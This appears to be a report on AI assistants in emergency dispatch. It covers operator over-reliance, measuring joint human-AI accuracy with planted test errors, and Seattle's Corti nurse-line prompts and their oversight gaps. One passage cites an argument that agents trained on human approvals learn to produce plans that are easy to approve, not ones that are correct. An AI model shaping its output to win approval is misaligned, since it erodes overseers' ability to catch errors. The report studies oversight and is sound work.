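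Seven of the eight pilots said they would need to be able to rely on the system and did not want to wonder whether it was correct while making a decision. One said he would not use it if he had to work that way, because it would occupy him more than deciding alone. Yet the pilots did not intend to trust it blindly. Six would double-check its output, and five would make their own decision before consulting it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pilots wanted to fit the tool into their own reasoning rather than supervise it.

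Continuous support helps reduce over-reliance because much of the thinking happens before the decision. Pilots track which airports are usable long before they need one. "I don't like to wait with my planning until the emergency occurs," one explained. Continuous support also gives people practice with the tool. Another pilot, who had diverted four or five times in twelve years, doubted that colleagues would be open to a system they encountered only during diversions.

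For the call about the collapsed father, an assistant of this kind would show a short list beside the call from the start, rather than announce "Suspect cardiac arrest" after a minute. The list would read: not waking, snoring, breathing not yet checked. The call-taker would see that his breathing had not been checked while she could still ask about it. At the swimming pool, the display would show the wind direction and the engine's distance from the gas before anyone had to approve anything.

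The interviews offer only limited evidence for this design. After seeing both mock-ups, five pilots preferred the ranking, mainly because it was less cluttered and made good options obvious, while two preferred the continuous hints. Five would have liked a combination. Nobody flew with either version, and the study did not measure whether hints lead to fewer errors. With hints, an operator may also stop looking for anything the assistant has not flagged. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested spoken AI support while physicians were still questioning the patient, also reports a sign of over-reliance. A sensible combination would provide continuous hints for every incident and a ranked recommendation when the operator asks for one.

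### When more reliance would help

Mitchell and colleagues believe that the problem grows as software moves from single suggestions to agents, which carry out many steps on their own. They summarize their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent, they argue, produces plans and actions faster than a person can review them, and repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. As people do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and situational awareness they would need to catch an error. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it learns to produce plans that are easy to approve, a version of the self-confirming learning described earlier.

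They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because reading them critically takes the same attention that long use wears down. The argument is plausible for a dispatch room where an agent ranks calls, moves ambulances and drafts records all night. However, its evidence comes largely from other work, including reports by software developers and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, and none of it measures how emergency operators change over the years.

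The strongest challenge to reducing reliance comes from cases where the assistant is more accurate than the person overseeing it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians, some of them trained in emergency medicine, diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes a later trial on treatment decisions, in which physicians with AI did better than those without it but no better than the AI alone. If such results held for cardiac arrest, any remedy that made call-takers more sceptical could lead to more deaths.

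By Chanda and colleagues' counts, the physicians were right in 521 of 736 decisions before seeing CORA. CORA was wrong in 48 of those 521, and it was right in 171 of the decisions the physicians got wrong.

| How the physicians might use CORA | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 521 | 70.8% |
| As they actually did | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always follow it | 521 + 171 − 48 = 644 | 87.5% |
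| Follow it only when it is right | 521 + 171 = 692 | 94.0% |

In the same study that documents physicians' over-reliance on CORA, always following its advice would have beaten their own use of it by almost five points, because they rejected good advice more often (61 decisions) than they accepted bad advice (17). A remedy that made them reject all advice more often would have moved them towards 70.8%, while one that helped them tell good advice from bad could have moved them towards 94%. This is a reason to prefer remedies that add evidence, such as the replayed snore or an independent rating, to those that only add effort.

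The figures come from multiple-choice questions in which the assistant had all the information the physicians had. On an emergency call, the operator may hear a gasp that the transcript leaves out, and nobody knows how accurate the assistant is in a gas attack. If a centre's own verified outcomes show that the assistant is clearly more accurate than its staff on a type of call, the centre can tell operators to follow the suggestion on those calls unless they know something the assistant doesn't, such as that the patient has just started talking. On other calls, it can ask operators to decide before they see the suggestion.

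## Testing the operator and the assistant together

An assistant that is right on 85% of calls can make a centre's decisions better or worse, depending on what operators do with its suggestions. A supplier can measure the assistant's accuracy on recorded calls, but that test doesn't measure how often operators reject correct warnings or accept false ones. A centre therefore has to test its operators and the assistant together before it tells operators to follow the assistant's suggestions on some type of call, or requires them to decide before seeing a suggestion.

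### Calculating joint accuracy

If each case has one right answer, four numbers determine how often the operator and assistant are right together:

joint accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × r × c

Here a is the share of suggestions that are right, f is the share of right suggestions the operator follows, r is the share of wrong suggestions she rejects, and c is how often she finds the right answer herself after rejecting a wrong one. Rejecting a right suggestion or accepting a wrong one always produces an error.

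In an invented example, the assistant is right on 85% of cases. Operators follow 95% of its right suggestions, reject 40% of its wrong ones and then decide correctly 90% of the time:

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.8615, or about 86.2%

If they reject only 10% of the wrong suggestions, the result is 82.1%, which is worse than the assistant alone.

A test therefore has to compare the operator alone, the assistant alone and both together, and report each result separately for cases where the assistant is right and cases where it is wrong. The next table shows these results for 2,000 cases, assuming operators alone are right on 75% of them.

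| Correct decisions | Assistant right (1,700 cases) | Assistant wrong (300 cases) | All 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 1,320 | 180 | 1,500 (75%) |
| Assistant alone | 1,700 | 0 | 1,700 (85%) |
| Together, rejecting 40% of wrong suggestions | 1,615 | 108 | 1,723 (86.2%) |
| Together, rejecting 10% of wrong suggestions | 1,615 | 27 | 1,642 (82.1%) |

Even in the better outcome, operators get 72 cases wrong that they would have got right without the assistant. The total doesn't show this loss because the gains on other cases are larger. If those 72 cases are mostly cardiac arrests and the gains are mostly sprained ankles, the centre should not accept the trade.

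With these numbers, operators have to reject at least 31% of wrong suggestions for the pair to match the assistant alone. A more accurate assistant can make matching it impossible. If it is right on 95% of cases and operators still reject 5% of its right suggestions, the pair reaches only 94.8% even when they reject every wrong one. A more accurate assistant can also lower the joint result if its wrong suggestions are harder to spot. If it is right on 88% of cases but operators reject only 10% of its wrong suggestions, the pair reaches 84.7%. With the less accurate assistant, whose wrong suggestions they reject 40% of the time, the pair reaches 86.2%.

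### Measuring reliance

The share of suggestions that operators accept is a poor substitute for these numbers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. With that same acceptance rate, people are right in every case if they override only the AI's errors and correct them all, but in only a third of cases if they override only its right answers.

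Questionnaires about trust don't solve this, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured behaviour instead. In most of them, participants decided alone, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* names the four possible outcomes when the advice and the first decision differ and one of them is right. They give two ratios:

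relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

In the study of dermatology physicians and the assistant CORA, relative AI reliance was 64% (110/171) and relative self-reliance was 65% (31/48). The physicians had room to improve both at accepting correct advice and at rejecting incorrect advice, which a single score would not have shown.

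Researchers can add further steps to separate the effect of the AI's prediction from that of its explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a test that reveals the two at different stages. A centre could use this design to find out whether replaying the snore helps call-takers more than the alert alone.

Asking operators to decide before they see the assistant's suggestion can itself reduce over-reliance, so if the live assistant shows its suggestion immediately, a two-step test will probably make operators look more independent than they are. In that case, the test should show suggestions as the live system does, and a separate group of operators should handle the same cases without the assistant. Only four of the 22 studies tested advice that participants saw from the start, and 20 of the 22 relied on novices.

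Results can also improve because people accept more advice of every kind. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by following an AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why this distinction matters. Participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations.

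| | Overall advice only | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Appropriate decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Participants made more correct decisions overall with the richer display because most of the advice was right, but they became no better at distinguishing right from wrong advice. Per 100 cases, they followed about 7.2 more right suggestions and overrode 2.1 fewer wrong ones. If accepting a wrong suggestion does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the richer display is the worse choice. That could easily be true of some decisions in an emergency centre, such as whether to send a crew into gas.

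### Why a test needs planted errors

The hardest quantity to measure is how often operators accept wrong suggestions, because a good assistant makes few of them. If the true rate is about 30%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes

n = 1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.10² ≈ 81 wrong suggestions

Operators have to handle about 810 ordinary cases to see 81 wrong suggestions if one suggestion in ten is wrong, and about 4,050 if one in fifty is. If the centre waited for these errors on live calls, operators would also accept about 24 of them, which would harm real patients. In a simulator, the centre can make one suggestion in four wrong, so 27 operators handling 12 cases each would see 81 wrong suggestions.

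The formula treats every response as independent, but responses from the same operator tend to be alike. Fotland, Berge and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, measured this similarity in simulated calls to Norwegian emergency primary care lines. For the medical quality of a call, the correlation within operators was 0.17. If acceptance of wrong suggestions is similar, the required number grows by

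1 + (m − 1) × 0.17

where m is the number of wrong suggestions each operator sees. With three each, the centre needs about 109 wrong suggestions instead of 81, and with nine each about 191. It is therefore better to test more operators than to give a few of them more cases.

The correlation within cases was higher still, at 0.42. If every operator sees the same three errors, the centre learns little about the assistant's other mistakes. The centre should plant many different errors and spread them across the operators.

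### Making planted errors believable

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on a task close to emergency dispatch in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers decided whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They heard reports of 12 cases, averaging about 90 seconds each, and had to answer no later than 30 seconds after each report ended. Each participant saw nine right recommendations and three wrong ones.

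The team chose cases from past emergencies at a children's hospital that a statistical model rated as borderline, so a wrong recommendation would look reasonable. For transfusions, two physicians independently reviewed each patient's record to establish the right answer, and the team dropped four cases on which the physicians disagreed. A centre needs a similar check, because it can't count a suggestion as wrong if its own experts disagree about the case.

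Participants made more correct decisions with a display that gave information and recommendations than without AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. A display that only organised the information did not significantly improve decisions compared with no AI, but its results also did not differ significantly from those of the display with recommendations. Neither display slowed participants down.

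The order of errors also matters. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), each participant saw 18 correct and six wrong recommendations about chest X-rays. The researchers put two wrong ones in each of three blocks and otherwise randomised the order. This prevents all the errors from falling at the start, when people are fresh, or at the end, when they are tired.

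The assistant's own past mistakes are the best test material for a dispatch room, because invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones the software actually makes. A centre that has run the assistant on recorded calls will have a supply of these mistakes, including emergencies for which it gave no alert. The study of 27 radiologists used planted mammogram errors, so, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, it measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool in use.

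Frequent errors are also artificial because they soon make the operator suspicious. If only one suggestion in fifty is wrong, the operator may have stopped checking by the time it appears. A test with many planted errors, such as one every fourth case, therefore probably underestimates over-reliance. A long run of right suggestions before the first error makes the test more realistic but longer. At five minutes a case, a session with three errors in 60 cases lasts five hours, compared with one hour for three errors in 12 cases.

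The centre also has to correct the final score for the simulator's inflated error rate. With the same behaviour as in the first example, a simulator in which 25% of suggestions are wrong gives a joint accuracy of 80.3%, but the expected accuracy in service is 86.2%. The centre can measure f, r and c in the simulator, but should take a from real calls.

### Is it fair to mislead operators?

Nobody should plant an error on a live call. In a simulator, a wrong suggestion can't harm a patient, but it still misleads the operator. Mastrianni and colleagues told participants that the system could occasionally make mistakes, but not how often. This is a reasonable compromise because participants can consent to the test without knowing which suggestions to distrust, though the warning may make them somewhat more careful than they would be on an ordinary shift.

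An operator can also learn a planted error and repeat it later. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified tissue samples with a biased AI and then without it, to test whether they would repeat its mistakes unaided, as people had in earlier research. The study reports that a warning about possible errors reduced this effect. An operator who accepts a planted "fall, head injury" for a man in cardiac arrest should therefore learn the right answer before she returns to work.

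The centre should tell operators when test sessions will take place and keep individual results out of performance reviews. If operators suspect that managers insert test errors into ordinary shifts, they may treat a genuine warning as another test. If a poor score can hurt their chances of promotion, they will reject more suggestions in the simulator than they would at work, and the centre will learn little about their usual behaviour.

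### Scoring the whole call

An assistant can improve the part of the job it covers while making another part worse. Fotland and colleagues tested a program that suggested questions and organised the operator's notes. Twenty-two nurses handled the same 15 simulated cases before they received the program and again with it five months later, giving 320 pairs of calls.

Medical quality rose from 6.83 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale. Operators chose the best level of urgency in 75% of calls, compared with 69%, but the overall change in triage accuracy was not significant. They became worse at collecting the patient's location. The program's questions did not cover location and its screen had no field for it, which may have drawn operators' attention elsewhere. In a real emergency, failing to get an address could outweigh any improvement in the rest of the questioning.

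The study cannot show how well the program would work on other calls, because the developers had also trained it on the 15 test cases. No group continued without the program, so some of the improvement could have come from five months of experience. A centre can avoid both problems by keeping its test cases from the supplier and giving some operators the assistant later than others.

### Do people with AI outperform the better of the two?

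For years, the best summary of the evidence was *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

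As mentioned earlier, the result depended on who was better alone. The combination gained when people were stronger (g = 0.46) and lost when the AI was (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for three tasks, and two of them show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

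Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an assistant may help experienced dispatchers even though novices using it perform worse than the software would alone, so a centre should test both groups.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that searches for new experiments on generative AI and updates the analysis automatically. By October 2026 the system had combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the pattern was much the same. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outliers changed the second figure to −0.20.

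Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included the AI working alone. The rest can show that an AI helped people, but not whether the people improved on the AI. The newer analysis also found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding supports testing an arrangement in which, for example, the assistant listens for abnormal breathing while the call-taker keeps all other judgements.

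These averages cannot predict the result in a particular dispatch room, because the experiments varied widely in their tasks, participants and results. A small test can also make the pair look worse than it is when compared with "the better of the two". Suppose an operator and an assistant each have a true accuracy of 80%, make independent errors, and each handle 100 cases. The better of their two scores will average about 82% by luck alone, so a pair that is also right 80% of the time will seem to fall short. To avoid this, the centre should identify the stronger party on one set of cases and compare the pair with that party on another.

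### A disaster-management comparison without a combined group

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) compared people with a learning agent. Each scenario had up to five steps, such as deciding whether a social media post was relevant to a disaster or whether a drone image showed a destroyed building. The agent learned by trial and error, gaining a point for a right answer and losing five for a wrong one. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 63.3% for 61 people who had experienced disasters as victims, volunteers or people who helped manage the response. The gap is about 25 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative difference of "38.93% higher accuracy".

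The agent received a confidence score for each possible answer from image and text classifiers, but not the posts and images themselves. Choosing the answer with the highest score was right 82.0% of the time, so about 19 of the 25 points come from the classifiers and six from the agent's learning. The human participants saw the posts and images but not the scores.

The study therefore has no combined condition, so it cannot show whether people would have done better with the scores, caught the agent's errors, or rejected its correct answers. If people followed and rejected the agent's advice at the rates in the first example, they would reach 87.9% accuracy, almost exactly the agent's own, but only a test could show the real rates.

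The comparison may also have favoured the agent. The researchers merged some damage categories, counting "minor damage" as major in satellite images but as no damage in drone images. The agent had millions of training steps to learn these conventions, while participants had a short tutorial. Only 12 of the 61 participants were involved in managing rescue or relief operations, and they were right 65.2% of the time. A fair combined test would give professionals the same training and classifier scores, then compare their results with and without the agent's recommendation, especially on the 12% of decisions the agent gets wrong.

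### Testing over weeks and months

A one-day test can't show what happens after operators get used to an assistant. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with repeated exposure. They propose measuring four effects, which the next table illustrates with invented results from a test in week 12.

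| Operators' previous 12 weeks | Assistant during the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | Off | 75% |
| Without the assistant | On | 86% |
| With the assistant | On | 82% |
| With the assistant | Off | 71% |

The immediate effect is the gain when operators first use the assistant, 86 − 75 = 11 points. The habituation effect is the change in assisted scores with regular use, 82 − 86 = −4 points. The two effects add up to the global effect, a gain of 7 points over never having the assistant. The skilling effect compares regular users with first-time users when both work without the assistant. It is 71 − 75 = −4 points, which means that regular users have become worse at working alone.

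In this example, the centre still benefits from the assistant, but less than the first day suggested, and an outage would leave it worse off than before it bought the software. The loss from habituation could come from operators accepting more wrong suggestions or ignoring more right ones. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which, though planted errors would measure this directly.

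The proposed "double wedge" design would estimate all four effects in one trial. Some operators always have the assistant, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some begin with it and lose it at different times. This avoids the problems of randomising each call separately, as the Copenhagen trial did, where an operator's habits carry over from calls with advice to calls without it and she never gets fully used to either condition.

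Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for a simple model in which people agree with the assistant more often as they use it:

long-run error = −(1 − p)(2a − 1)β

Here p is the share of calls with advice, a is the assistant's accuracy, and β is how much constant use raises the chance that users agree with the advice. With p = 0.5, a = 0.85 and β = 0.2, the trial underestimates the benefit by 7 percentage points. If users instead lose patience with false alerts, a similar formula shows that the trial overestimates the benefit.

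The double wedge needs many participants. In simulations where automation bias grew over time, it estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising each call did, but only with at least about 175 decision-makers when habits were strong and about 833 when they were weaker. A single centre won't have that many. It could still delay the assistant for a few operators and test everyone in a simulator at the start, after a month and after six months, with the assistant turned off for part of each session. Operators at neighbouring desks also influence one another, so a regional service would get cleaner results by introducing the assistant in one centre at a time.

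### Retesting an assistant that changes

The four effects are defined for an algorithm that stays the same throughout the trial. Wang and Baiocchi leave for future work the case in which people and software adapt to each other. Until someone develops a method for that case, a centre can test a fixed copy of the assistant and run a new test for each new version.

A retest should involve operators who are used to the old version and include some cases that only the old version gets right. The centre should run one session when operators first use the new version and another a few weeks later, with different cases. Fotland and colleagues reused their cases after five months, during which each operator had handled an estimated 780 to 1,410 other calls, and still could not rule out that some operators remembered the cases.

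A small retest can detect only a large deterioration. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of wrong suggestions that operators accept takes about 90 wrong suggestions for each version, and detecting a rise to 40% takes about 350. These figures assume the usual 80% power and don't allow for similarity between responses from the same operator. A centre with 30 operators who each see three wrong suggestions would probably miss the smaller rise, so a finding of "no significant change" wouldn't prove that the update is safe.

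A new screen layout also calls for a retest, even if the model is the same. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that changing only how advice was shown to people changed how much of it they followed.

If the assistant learns from individual operators, each operator can work through one set of cases with her adapted copy and a comparable set with a fresh copy. The centre should vary the order and swap the sets between operators. If operators accept more wrong suggestions from their adapted copies than from the fresh ones, the adaptation is making operator and assistant perform worse together, even if the assistant's accuracy alone has not changed. The simulator copies must not pass anything back to the live system, or the assistant may learn from the planted errors.

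## Checking who really decides once the system is in use

A simulator test can't show what operators do with suggestions over hundreds of ordinary shifts, so a centre has to keep collecting evidence from live calls. The Seattle Fire Department has used an assistant on live medical 911 calls since December 2023. Its officials say that dispatchers make the decisions. That may be true, but no one can confirm it from the figures the department has released.

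### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

The software comes from Corti, the Danish company whose cardiac-arrest model Copenhagen tested. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (The Seattle Times) that the department agreed in 2019 to share its calls with Corti. The agreement describes an application that "trains itself by listening to actual calls". The department first used the AI to check completed calls, because staff could review only a small share of them. It added live prompts in December 2023.

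The prompts suggest transferring callers to a Texas nurse line that the city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), has run for Seattle since 2022. The nurses can give advice, arrange virtual care, send a caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. According to Seattle IT's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026), the software listens to the first 30 seconds of a call and flags minor cases with a "visual cue only". Fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council that the message depends on the caller's words, pace and tone.

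The department has a reasonable case for this design. It has few ambulances and rising call numbers, and the prompts concern only calls that seem minor. Assistant chief Chris Lombard says the dispatcher keeps "the ultimate authority" and nobody is penalised for ignoring a prompt, which would meet one of the conditions for real authority. Corti says that trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols, and that Corti may not use Seattle's data to train models for other customers. According to Beekman in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*, experts also support nurse lines in principle, provided they have safeguards.

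Seattle removed one of those safeguards in 2022, when it exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from its arrival-time standards and stopped tracking how long callers wait for them. A dispatcher who transfers a caller therefore has no routine way to learn whether help came in 20 minutes or ten hours, so although she has the final say, she lacks the information to judge whether she is using it well.

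### What a 32% rise in transfers can show

In a company announcement (Corti, 2024), the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology and its prompts with "over 50 percent more referrals" to nurse lines. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected the increase to 32%. Sayre had also hoped that dispatchers would use the nurse line at more similar rates, but Beekman reports that he told a symposium in 2025 that this hadn't happened. Lombard said the department had no measures to share with the public on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers.

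The 32% rise in transfers after the prompts began doesn't show that the prompts caused it. The nurse line was less than two years old at the time, so transfers might have kept growing anyway as dispatchers got used to it. An increase in minor calls could also explain part of the rise. If those calls rose by 10%, for example, the share that dispatchers transferred rose by only 20%, since 1.32/1.10 = 1.20. New training or a shortage of ambulances could account for some of the rest.

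The rise in transfers also doesn't show that dispatchers usually follow the prompts. Suppose transfers went from 1,000 to 1,320 and the prompts caused all 320 extra ones. If the software had prompted dispatchers on 400 calls they would otherwise have kept, they followed 80% of those prompts. If it had prompted them on 3,200 such calls, they followed 10%.

Whether the extra transfers were right needs a separate check. Suppose 50 of the original 1,000 transferred callers (5%) needed urgent care. Dispatchers had probably been transferring the clearest minor cases already, so the added callers would be harder to judge. If 20% of those 320 needed urgent care, wrong transfers would more than double, from 50 to 114, while the overall error rate would rise only from 5% to 8.6%.

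Most callers sent to the nurse line still go to hospital by ambulance, which also reduces the benefit. If 60% do, 320 extra transfers save 128 ambulance trips.

The lack of consistency is the most informative of the published results, though it can be read in two ways. For example, two dispatchers with equal numbers of calls might transfer 4% and 8% of them before the prompts arrive, and 4% and 12% afterward. The average would rise by a third, from 6% to 8%, and the gap between them would double. If all dispatchers followed the software, they would have become more alike, so their continued differences are some evidence that it hasn't taken over the decision. But the response a caller gets still depends on who answers, which is the problem Sayre wanted to solve.

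Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and proposed extending it to more serious calls. The published results show only that transfers rose after the prompts began. A wrong transfer would do more harm on a serious call, so the department should first show how often wrong transfers happen on minor calls.

### The death of Pamela Hogan

In 2022, Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after being transferred to the nurse line, although she called 911 back several times. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she died without receiving care. Both denied the allegations, partly because it was unclear exactly when she died and whether the wait killed her. AMR settled the suit in the summer of 2026.

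OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, links the software to delayed responses and a wrongful-death lawsuit. Hogan's case doesn't support that link. The department says it began using AI during live calls in December 2023, the year after her call. (Corti's chief executive has written that cities like Seattle have had "real-time" AI support since 2019, but Lombard says the earlier use covered only completed calls.)

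Her case shows how badly a transfer to the nurse line can go, whether or not a prompt led to it, because the same relaxed standards still apply. Reporters haven't identified anyone harmed after a live prompt, but that is weak reassurance because the city doesn't track what happens to the callers it transfers.

### The council's questions and the 2019 memo

The city council's public safety committee questioned the department in September 2026. Scoggins repeated that the dispatcher decides, and officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed the assurance that humans remain in the loop. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that Scoggins also acknowledged a gap in tracking.

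The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track waits for nurse-ordered ambulances and consider time standards for them. AMR would have to agree, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025. This negotiation may matter more for the AI than the discussion of who is in the loop. Without AMR's data, the university can count transfers but can't measure the most serious consequence of a wrong one.

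A warning that a city technology officer gave the department in 2019 became public in November. She had said that AI could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). She also recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, but The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that these recommendations apparently led to almost no action. Her memo identified a risk but did not find that the software was biased. The risk seems greater for software that uses pace and tone, since an accent, a speech disability or a stroke can change both.

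Experts have called on the department to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. Suspension would be easy, because dispatchers used the nurse line without prompts for almost two years. But if the prompts do free ambulances for people in danger, suspending them would lose that benefit, and it would also prevent a comparison of calls with and without them. Hiding the prompts on a random half of calls during the evaluation would be better, if the city first gets the waiting times from AMR. If it can't get them, suspension is the safer choice. Seattle IT's next AI report to the council is due on 31 December 2026 and could include the evaluation's plan and measures.

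### What to record on each call

A centre can avoid Seattle's position by deciding before launch what its software will record.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The suggestion's wording, and when it appeared and disappeared | Shows how long the operator had to read it |
| Versions of the model, threshold and stored memory | Links a change in behaviour to an update |
| The model's score on every call, with or without a suggestion | Allows a search for missed cases |
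| What the operator had entered beforehand | Separates influence from agreement |
| What she did, and when | Shows acceptance, change, rejection or no response |
| Calls waiting and other open alerts | Shows what else needed her attention |
| The caller's language, and any interpreter or text relay | Allows comparison between groups |
| What happened to the caller | Shows whether the suggestion was right |

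The operator's entry before the prompt appears is especially useful for finding out who decides. If she had already selected the nurse line, the prompt changed nothing, and counting it as "accepted" would exaggerate the software's influence. A prompt based on the first 30 seconds may appear before she has asked most of her questions, so there may be no earlier entry to compare it with. On minor calls, a centre could delay the prompt until she has entered her own choice.

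Version records matter in Seattle because Corti has trained its model on the city's calls. If that training treats every transferred call as a correct example, the 32% rise would lead the software to suggest more transfers, which is the self-confirming learning described earlier. The department should be able to state which transfers the training treats as correct, and the log should record when retraining changed the model's behaviour.

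The EU requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which is too short for this purpose. The Hogan suit, for example, ended about four years after her call. Storing health information for years creates a privacy risk, which the centre can reduce by keeping the log separate from the audio and limiting who may link them.

### Following what happened to callers

For a nurse-line transfer, useful outcomes to track include another 911 call within a day, the time until an ambulance arrived, the patient's vital signs on arrival, admission to hospital and death within a week. Seattle already has some of the means to collect them. University of Washington Department of Emergency Medicine's *Data system gives EMS leaders real-time insight into 911 response* (2026) describes a system that joins the fire department's dispatch data to patient care records and has cut data preparation for cardiac-arrest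 research from months to weeks. AMR and the hospitals that receive Seattle's patients use the same medical-records software as the fire department, according to Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026). People who stayed at home or took an Uber may leave no ambulance record, so staff would need to phone a random sample of them.

The centre should track what happens to callers after operators reject a suggestion as well as after they accept one. The next table shows why, using two invented centres where the software suggests 1,000 transfers and 81 of the callers need urgent care.

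| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers accepted | 700 | 700 |
| Of these, callers who needed urgent care | 21 (3%) | 57 (8%) |
| Transfers rejected | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, callers who needed urgent care | 60 (20%) | 24 (8%) |

Dispatchers at both centres override 30% of suggestions. In Centre A, they reject the transfer for about three-quarters of the callers in danger, so their judgement protects people from the software's errors. Centre B's dispatchers have the same formal authority, but they protect callers no better than if they rejected suggestions at random.

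Outcomes need careful reading because the decision can affect them. A patient who got an ambulance quickly may look well by the time a doctor sees her, and a long wait can turn a minor condition into a serious one. Clinicians can reduce this problem by listening to a sample of calls without knowing what the software suggested, what the dispatcher did or how the patient fared.

### Reading the override rate

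The override rate is not a measure of human control, as four invented sets of 100 suggestions show. Managers may treat it as one because it is easy to calculate every day.

| Suggestions that were right | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones rejected | Override rate | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1 | 4 | 5% | 0 |
| 80 | 4 | 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 20 | 2 | 78 | 80% | 2 |
| 90 | 72 | 8 | 80% | 2 |

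A 5% override rate can come from excellent software and attentive operators, or from operators who let 19 wrong suggestions through. It can also come from a screen that makes refusing a suggestion slow, or from a log that records a lack of response as agreement. An 80% rate may mean that operators are rejecting bad advice, as in the third row, or good advice, as in the fourth. They may also be unable to follow the advice because the nurse line is full.

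Setting a target for the override rate would make it even less useful. If managers expect at least 5% overrides, operators can reach that by rejecting a few suggestions at random. A sudden change in the rate is a better reason to investigate than any particular level. If overrides fall from 20% to 5% within a month, reviewers can listen to 50 cases in which operators accepted the suggestion. Even if they find no wrong suggestions, up to about 6% of accepted suggestions could still be wrong (the upper end of a 95% interval), so the centre should repeat the review.

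### Comparing operators, shifts and callers

Comparing operators can reveal a training problem or a confusing screen, but small differences may be due to chance. Someone who overrides 20% of suggestions in the long run could override anywhere from 12% to 28% of a given 100. The centre should use these comparisons to find problems, not to rank its staff. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates told Beekman that incentives to agree with the AI could erode the human's role. Comparing shifts can show whether operators accept more wrong suggestions when many calls are waiting.

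The centre should compare error rates as well as transfer rates across groups of callers, because groups may call about different problems. If 3% of accepted transfers are wrong overall but 6% are wrong for callers with a certain accent, the centre needs about 750 accepted transfers in each group to detect the difference with 80% power. A small language community might not have that many accepted transfers in several years.

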